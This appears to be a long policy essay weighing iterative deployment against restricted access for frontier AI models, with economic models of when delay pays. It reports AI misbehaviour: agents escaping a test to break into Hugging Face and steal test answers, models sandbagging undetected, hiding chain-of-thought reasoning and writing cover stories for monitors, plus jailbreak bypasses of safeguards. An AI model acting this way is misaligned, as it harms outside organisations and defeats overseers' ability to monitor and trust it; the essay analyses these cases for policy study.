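The second argument is that people adapt better to many small changes than to one large one. A teacher who sees a chatbot write a passable essay can change the homework before a better chatbot arrives. Lawmakers can try a system before they write rules for it. If companies developed AI in private for ten years and then released the result, everyone would have to adjust at once to something they had never seen.

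OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that daily life hardly changed when computers became able to pass for human in conversation, a milestone known as the Turing test. This is some evidence that people take such steps calmly, but it may only mean that most people had not yet begun to adapt.

Mistakes also do less harm while systems are weak. A chatbot that follows a stranger's instructions over its owner's will embarrass somebody, but an agent with the same flaw and access to a company's bank account could ruin the company. It is much better for developers to discover the flaw in the chatbot. However, early release can reveal only the flaws that weak systems have. Testers can't learn much about catching a deceptive model from one that is too weak to deceive them, which was part of Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023.

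### Benefits that arrive sooner

The fourth argument is that if AI helps people, they gain by getting it earlier, whether or not anyone learns from the release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, credit AI with speeding up science, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects people to do far more with AI than they could with steam engines or electricity.

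OpenAI also thinks it matters who receives the benefits. Its *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future in which many people hold power is safer than one in which a few companies or governments do, because more of the world can then help build its defences. Its *Introducing AI Futures* adds that the balance of power would also be wrong if any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of others.

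The benefits of useful systems are a good reason to release them early, but they do not show that doing so is safe. This argument also supports large steps as much as small ones, since bigger improvements bring more benefit. A company that relies mainly on it has less reason to stop and study what it has released.

### Wildavsky on trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made a general case for this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed requiring proof of safety before anyone tried a new technology, a policy he called "trial without error." His opening example was jogging. Men are more likely to have a heart attack while running than while sitting, but those who run regularly have fewer heart attacks overall. A rule against running would prevent the heart attacks that happen during runs, but it would also remove this long-term benefit. Wildavsky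 thought most technologies mixed harm and good in this way, and that people could learn how much of each to expect only by trying things on a small scale and correcting their mistakes.

Wildavsky distinguished between anticipation, which means predicting a particular danger and preventing it, and resilience, which means building up the ability to recover from dangers nobody predicted. He accepted that anticipation is better when people can predict the danger reliably and know what to do about it. When they can't, they waste money and effort on the wrong precautions and have less left for the real emergency. He also believed that wealth and knowledge were the main sources of resilience, so a society could make itself less safe by slowing growth.

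The philosopher Robert Goodin objected to nuclear power on the grounds that trial and error is suitable only when people have good reason to expect small errors and can recognise and correct them quickly. A reactor could fail catastrophically, he argued, and radiation might cause illnesses that appeared too late to change the policy. Wildavsky answered that a demand for guarantees would also rule out the small trials by which people learn to make a technology safe. This is a good answer only where the danger can first be tested on a small scale.

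### Altman's defence in the autumn of 2026

Altman still defended the approach in 2026, after OpenAI had found that one of its models might have critical hacking ability. In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, he named two great dangers, that people would lose control of AI and that in trying to prevent this they would let power collect in very few hands. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he preferred real deployment, incident reports and constant revision to rehearsing the consequences in a laboratory, and thought the safe use of ChatGPT by a billion people had shown that this works.

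The release of ChatGPT is evidence that models of the kind already released do not cause sudden mass harm. But it provides little evidence about slow harms, which a company might not notice, or about models with abilities ChatGPT has never had.

In October Sam Altman told Politico that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and the agency it gives them. He would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*). He said this did not apply to the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. He also rejected the idea that, because the technology is so dangerous, one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, calling that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting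 some risks*, presents the remarks as a rebuff to Anthropic's call for slower development, although Altman had backed that call three weeks earlier.

Every society accepts some harm from useful things such as cars, so Altman's principle is hard to reject outright. Consent is again the problem, because a pensioner can lose her savings to an AI-assisted scam without ever having used the product. With cars, legislatures decided how much danger to tolerate and made drivers carry insurance so that victims could get compensation. Altman's argument would be stronger if it included similar arrangements for AI.

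At the New York Times's DealBook summit on 18 November, Altman went further and argued that the only known way to make the technology safe is to bring it into contact with reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which draws on the newspaper's report. He described the recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others as lessons in that process. He also criticised the race between companies and said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted" (Katz (2026), *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

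The Hugging Face incident fits his argument poorly. OpenAI did learn from it, and restricted its research systems as a result. But the agents were working inside the company, and the organisations they attacked were not customers trying out a new product. The incident is evidence that a developer can harm outsiders before it has released anything, and staged releases do nothing to prevent that. The claim that contact with reality is the only way also seems too strong. OpenAI itself tests models in isolated environments, and it announced that same week that outside researchers from METR and Apollo Research would examine its models.

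### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reach some of the same conclusions as Altman from a very different view of AI. They doubt that superintelligence, which Altman expects, is a coherent idea. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies and that it will change society over decades. A normal technology can still be important in their sense of the term, which also covers electricity and the internet.

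Their argument depends on separating several things that people call progress. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and firms then have to adopt the products, and whole industries have to reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electricity while they used it only to replace steam. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and retrained their workers, which took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central power station.

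Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows the spread of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 kinds of software that organisations use to make decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of it relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Carmakers used a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took them more than twenty years because they could not let a car learn from thousands of crashes. Of the companies that hurried, Uber sold its driverless unit, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo.

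If AI spreads this slowly, societies have time to correct their mistakes, and policy should help them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, in much the same sense as Wildavsky. Governments would protect the free press and the labour market, pay for research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report incidents, and shield whistleblowers. Defenders would get good AI tools. Developers of email filters and web browsers would concentrate on stopping fraud where it reaches the victim, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief.

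This strengthens the case for step-by-step release in one respect, because the two men do not trust companies to do the learning and want public evidence and regulation of high-stakes uses. They also admit that if they are wrong about the future, some of their measures, such as encouraging open-weight models, would make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course.

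### How the theory stands at the end of 2026

They have been largely right about ordinary adoption. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. A quarter of American businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Altman has moved towards the same view. According to 虎嗅网, he expected GPT-4 to overturn the software industry quickly, and admits that he underestimated the inertia of people and companies. He still handles his email by copying and pasting, although his company makes an agent that could help.

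Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, fit the theory less well. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. In September OpenAI launched agents called Dots, which can send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts, and by December it had extended them from its expensive plans to subscribers paying $20 a month. Many of these accounts may see little use. But hospitals and airlines are slow to adopt AI because their boards, insurers and regulators can refuse it, and a person can give an agent access to a bank card without approval from any such body.

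Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction looks less likely to hold since June 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result does not refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had noted about an earlier test.

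Their view that risk comes mainly from deployment is harder to defend. Adoption has been fastest inside the AI companies, where models now write most of the code, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident caused damage without having any customers. Slow adoption elsewhere gives schools and hospitals time to adapt, but offers little protection against an accident at an AI developer.

### The dispute over GPT-2

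Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and now one of its critics, helped to invent its method of releasing models in steps. He was closely involved in the release of GPT-2 in 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version and let a few news outlets try a demonstration of the largest. It published a medium version in May, a larger one in August and the full model in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied questions such as how credible readers found the model's news stories. By August, two graduate students at Brown University had released their own copy of the full model. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

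In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cited this episode as an example of the old way of thinking, with its "outsized caution". Brundage replied that the company was rewriting history. He insisted that the release had foreshadowed iterative deployment, with OpenAI sharing lessons at each step, and that none of the caution had come from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He suspected the company of setting up a burden of proof under which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act and would "otherwise, just keep shipping".

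Brundage was defending his own work, but his argument about 2019 is the stronger one. Fake news and spam do not depend on a sudden leap to AGI. OpenAI can fairly answer that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, as many academics had said at the time. Some of them had called the delay a publicity stunt. But a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears, and this one meant waiting nine months for a model with few practical uses.

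OpenAI had finished the full GPT-2 before it released the first version, so it already knew the most capable model it could release in any later step. Starting with ChatGPT, each step has instead been a new model whose abilities the developer was still discovering, a difference that neither side stressed.

### How large the steps are

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to the next. He also found it strange that the company wanted to rely less on theory, since it makes sense to use every available tool.

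OpenAI could reply that it does release models often, which keeps the differences down. The trouble is that frequent releases leave less time to learn from each one. The relationship is simple:

pace of progress = size of each step ÷ time between steps

If safety requires steps below a certain size and a minimum time to study each one, it also limits how fast a company can advance. Suppose researchers need a year to find out how a release has affected its users. If the company releases a model every eight weeks, six more will have come out before they finish. Engineers can spot a new kind of fraud within days, so the same schedule may be slow enough for managing some harms but far too fast for others.

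Companies can also increase the number of people exposed gradually. In The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2023) imagines a drug company announcing that it will handle its product's known safety problems through "gradual iterative deployment". He argues that nobody would accept this, because drug companies must first test their products on informed volunteers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute similarly told Nolan that OpenAI was experimenting recklessly on the public.

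The comparison with drugs partly supports OpenAI, because drug testing proceeds in steps and companies keep studying a drug after it reaches the market. But a drug company starts with a few dozen volunteers and adds more only after reviewing the results. OpenAI has usually thought of its steps as increases in ability, and it made ChatGPT available to anyone who wanted it on the first day. The gradual rollout of Dots was closer to a drug trial, although subscribers moved up the queue by paying more, whereas researchers choose trial participants based on what they can learn from them.

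### Waiting after each step

Alexander accepted OpenAI's reasoning in 2023 but asked why the company did not follow it. If gradual release is meant to let society adapt, a company should wait to release each model until society has adapted to the last one and researchers have learned what they can from it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February and released GPT-4 in March, before anyone had adapted to the earlier two. He also pointed out that releasing harmless chatbots can do harm indirectly, by drawing money into the field and leaving researchers less time before dangerous systems arrive. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he thought this was probably an overreaction.

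Alexander then tried to reconstruct the reasons a careful company might have for hurrying:

- A company learns more about safety from strong models than from weak ones. If it has a two-year lead over less careful rivals, it should save the lead and spend it just before the dangerous systems arrive.
- If researchers find the efficient methods now, later progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they don't, a future AI might find those methods itself and improve very quickly without anyone noticing.
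- A frightening but limited accident could unite people behind safety measures. Moving fast now might leave more time between that accident and the real danger.

He doubted all three, mainly because they require so much to go right later. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months, so leads had not lasted. Safety researchers told him they already had more than enough to study. And the companies would have to become cautious just when their models were most profitable.

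Events since then have supported parts of each side. Amodei's change of mind supports the claim that time is worth more now than in 2023, and companies have begun to delay a little. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. The Hugging Face incident was also something of a fire alarm, and it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. But six weeks is a small part of a two-year lead, and rivals are as close behind as Alexander expected.

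OpenAI has since moved closer to his version of its policy. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman would raise the limits as confidence in the safety measures grew. The 2023 plan set no such condition for the next step. How well the proposal works depends largely on who judges whether the condition has been met and whether rivals agree to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that the company also wants an international body with the power to slow development, because it expects AI systems doing AI research to set the pace.

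### Surviving the lesson

*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* mainly argues that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. It is part of a series in which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write for themselves and not for the institute. OpenAI treats safety as a science that advances through deployment. The response argues that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone, and can reason from what they already know, such as the fact that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, often without meaning to.

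The response also argues against the idea that continuous progress is safe. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, and that trend can be very steep. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and expects the transformation to begin within a few years. A company could predict such rapid progress accurately and still have no time to react.

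Finally, MIRI's author objects to OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help solve alignment, which OpenAI admits is unproven. Nobody knows whether an AI able to solve alignment would already be able to cause a catastrophe. A company that builds one to find out takes that risk before it has the solution.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that dangerous systems are unlikely to get that far, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignores traffic laws, its owners will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems, but much less so for a system that behaves well while people would notice its mistakes and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that better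 detection tools will help to solve. They may be right, but those tools would have to work before release, so learning from failure could not be the main protection.

Altman also thinks the world should not accept loss of control. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether developers can tell in advance which step might cause it. If they could do so reliably, they could proceed in steps and stop before that one. MIRI's author thinks nobody knows which step that is, and OpenAI has not shown that it does.

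### Four conditions

Iterative deployment works when the steps are small, the harms are visible, there is time to respond and the developer can withdraw what it released.

A step is small if what developers learned from the last model still applies to the next one, whatever the difference in their test scores. Developers could check this by writing down, before each release, what they expect the new model to do and which safeguards they expect to hold. If these predictions are repeatedly wrong, the steps are too large for releasing in steps to work as a way of managing harm.

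Some harms are easier to trace to a product than others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a driverless car hits someone, the public quickly learns which company made it, and the company's reputation suffers. But researchers can argue for years about whether an app has made teenagers unhappier. Some uses of AI may cause harms that are just as hard to trace, so somebody has to plan how to measure them before the release, which hardly anyone did for Facebook.

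Managing harm as it appears works only if people can notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out before the damage becomes severe. Sometimes no human can act fast enough. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading apparently helped to make American share prices plunge and recover within minutes, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Developers of fast-moving agents may need similar safeguards, which they would have to install before the first accident.

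A developer can withdraw a model it hosts if nobody has stolen the weights and the developer is willing to lose the income and the goodwill of customers who depend on the model. After releasing an open-weight model such as GPT-2, it can only withhold the next version.

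## The case for restricting access to the strongest systems

A developer that doubts it could respond to harm in time has options between releasing a model to everyone and waiting. It can release the models it understands well enough and give the others only to selected users, or keep them inside the company. It can also offer most of a model's abilities to the public and the dangerous ones only to people it has vetted.

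The main reason to restrict access is to let defenders prepare first. A criminal can use a software flaw to break into a system, and the owner can repair the same flaw, so a great deal depends on who finds it first. When Anthropic restricted access to a model that could find such flaws in April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison thought the industry needed the time to prepare (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

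Restricting access also lets a company learn from a few users before it has many. It can watch fifty organisations closely, and any mistake will reach fewer people. But the company chooses these users because it trusts them, and a bank's security team will not show it what a fraudster would try. The company has to test its safeguards against misuse some other way, and Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

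### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In a few weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. They would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

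By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also acknowledged that the company had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone and described its safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic must have been close to finishing those safeguards on 2 June, but outsiders could not have known this from its statement.

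Anthropic released the new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public form, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model answers those requests instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, for selected users, is the same model without the hacking safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that unlocks a range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a short trial.

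Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that other public models could find the same flaws and that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law.

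The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fortune (2026) reported the commerce secretary's confirmation that officials had worked with the company for two weeks. The episode proved that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even one that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each one on four points:

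- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic is right about the other models.

### Whether the feared abilities were real

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected hype because outsiders could not evaluate the powerful model Anthropic was describing. Others pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which did about as well on many hacking tests, and no catastrophe had followed.

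Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to crash a program or take control of a machine. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models were already near the top score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models.

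The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

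The clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. An owner can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, although a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and saves time on false alarms. This is a stronger case for restriction than the one in Anthropic's announcement, because an immediate general release might have helped attackers more than defenders.

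### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put tighter limits on what Astra could do than on who could use it. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's hacking ability was Critical, which the company had been unable to rule out in August. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

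OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access would get it first, and paying subscribers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people doing defensive work. Apart from those abilities, Astra's first users got the model only days before the public, whereas Mythos Preview's first users had two months before the public got a comparable model.

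OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra acting without permission. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

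1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Astra's actual failure rate should be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI uses classifiers and account checks in addition to the model's own refusals. The calculation still shows why OpenAI needs those extra layers.

To test whether Astra would act without permission, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking exercises in a simulation where it could cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being caught. Because OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought, Astra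 is harder to check than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it behaved better in the hacking exercises.

### What employees told Axios

Anthropic and OpenAI both have models much stronger than those they sell. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe these models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story to satisfy the monitors.

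Some employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A middle proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders only products for particular fields, such as business, science and mathematics. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Axios relied on two dozen anonymous sources, not a survey, so readers can't tell what number it means by "many". The report also gives no test results. But the sources were well placed to know, and OpenAI had already published a milder version of the same finding about Astra. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own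 disadvantage. In the replies Axios quotes, neither company denies that the strongest models are hard to control.

### Danger inside the company

Anthropic's answer is also the most serious objection to keeping models internal, and the Hugging Face incident had already demonstrated it. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model it never intended to release. It had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see the most the models could do. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

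Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had reported the break-in to the police but did not know who was responsible.

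Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were behind the breach of Hugging Face's systems. It later disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the research model did most of the damage and that the agents also got into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says the case will probably raise questions about liability and what companies must disclose.

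A stricter release policy would not have prevented the incident, since the research model was already closed to everyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the intrusion, which would mean its customers were in one way better protected than Hugging Face. But releasing the research model would not have made it safer to test. The incident is a reason to control the company's internal use of its models as carefully as their release.

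Limiting a model to a company's own staff can also catch problems early, before more people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. This approach works only if the failures stay within the company, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that this model had escaped its isolated workspace and posted to the public website GitHub.

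### Assessors inside the companies

Companies could let outsiders watch, as Anthropic agreed to do in September 2026 and OpenAI in November. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR, one of OpenAI's assessors, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the text.

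The arrangement makes it harder for a company to hide a problem, but the company still controls access. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Assessors who find something alarming may have to choose between keeping quiet and losing their access. A legal right of entry, which the SAFE AI Act would give to government evaluators, would remove that choice. Assessors also need to be there before something goes wrong, with a way to reach someone who can stop a test, because the six-day investigation could only explain the break-in after it had happened.

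### Copies within months

A restriction protects people only until somebody else releases a comparable model without it. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Other models may match some of Mythos's abilities sooner. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented.

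Supporters of restriction can reply that the delay was always meant to be temporary. What matters is whether defenders use it in time:

time to find, repair and update < time until a comparable model is freely available

Anthropic thinks Mythos-class models have made finding software flaws so quick that most of the delay now comes from checking, reporting and repairing them. A browser maker can send a repair to most of its users within weeks, so a six-month head start is useful, but a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates gains almost nothing from it. Attackers can also benefit from AI without Mythos, as the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn showed.

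The head start that restricting access gives defenders is less useful in biology, because a vaccine can take years to develop, test and produce in sufficient quantity, far longer than a software update. Restricting dangerous biological abilities therefore helps mainly by keeping them from attackers, and this protection ends once an open-weight model has them. Defenders could still use the time to stockpile protective equipment and improve outbreak monitoring, but they would need to start well before such a model is released.

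### People left off the list

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the opposite lesson from the break-in. He said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. His own staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the safeguards blocked them because the providers could not tell them from attackers. They instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it, though it did not present this as an argument against safeguards.

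OpenAI added Hugging Face to its list of trusted users after the break-in, but access would have been more useful before it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limited at launch to a few major technology companies. By June about 200 organisations had joined or were about to, though Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. In October Anthropic replaced the single list with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. This helps, but people still have to know they are a target and apply before the attack.

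Secrecy also leaves teachers, voters and legislators unable to prepare for a model they have never used. But a developer can tell the public about a model's abilities without giving everyone access to them. For many of the flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. The code reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute it and check that the company was telling the truth in April.

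This works for a list of software flaws, but there is no similar way to show a school how a new model will affect homework. Fable 5 and Astra largely avoid the problem because the public can use most of their capabilities. The objection is much stronger against the proposal to keep future frontier models entirely inside the companies. People would then feel the effects of those models, through new products and lost jobs, without having used anything like them.

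### Power in a few firms

That proposal would also give a few companies sole use of the most powerful AI systems. They could use these systems to build the next models, choose which industries to sell to, or enter those industries themselves. OpenAI has argued against this concentration of power.

This worry applied only mildly to Glasswing. Its launch partners were mostly very large firms, but everyone who uses their software benefits from the repairs. But the user of a model that can design drugs or prove theorems can keep the results. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He published the proof, but a company with a valuable new drug would have good reason to patent it.

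General release would spread only part of that power, since the developer of a hosted model still controls the computers, the prices and the safeguards. Publishing the weights would spread it much further and make a recall impossible. People who want neither outcome need someone other than the developer to decide who gets access. Government is the obvious candidate, but the June order against Fable 5 showed how badly government decisions can go without a proper process. By Anthropic's account, the order came in a letter at 5:21 p.m., took effect at once and gave no details of the danger.

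OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for strong national institutions, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate frontier models. These institutions would then agree on common methods, accept one another's evidence and coordinate their response to incidents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called for common safety standards and thinks AI laboratories cannot deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business.

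Standards of this kind would let outsiders check a company's claim that a model is safe enough to release or too dangerous. They would not determine who should have access to a model that fails to meet them. The bills in Congress that require approval before release would let officials keep such a model from the public, but its developer could keep using it unless the law also covered internal deployment.

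## Economic models of when waiting is worth its cost

An official who could hold back a model would still have to judge when the delay was worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice, whether to build on wild land, and showed that keeping the choice open can have a value of its own. An owner who leaves a valley alone can still build there next year, but wilderness lost to building cannot be restored. If better information about the valley's worth will arrive later, only an owner who waited can make full use of it. Economists call this extra value of waiting quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who cares only about the average outcome, not the risk.

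In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes three conditions for waiting to be worthwhile. The outcome must be uncertain, the action must be irreversible, and there must be a chance to learn more.

### A two-period example

Suppose a company can release an AI system in the first of two periods, in the second, or never. The system is harmless with probability 0.9 and harmful with probability 0.1. If it is harmless, it yields 10 in each period of use.

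Take a harm of 30 that ends when the company withdraws the system after one period. Releasing now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15

If the company waits one period while tests reveal the truth, it will release only a harmless system, but it will have lost a period of benefits:

0.9 × 10 = 9

The company should release now, because it will know the truth by the end of the first period either way, and if it releases, it also earns something in the meantime.

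Now suppose that the harm totals 300 and withdrawing the system would not undo it. Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12. Waiting for the tests is still worth 9, because the company never releases a harmful system. But if the company learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same odds a period later with only one period of benefits left, and release is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 300 = −21. Without learning, release has negative value in either period, so the best choice is never to release.

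| | Harm of 30, reversible | Harm of 300, irreversible |
|---|---|---|
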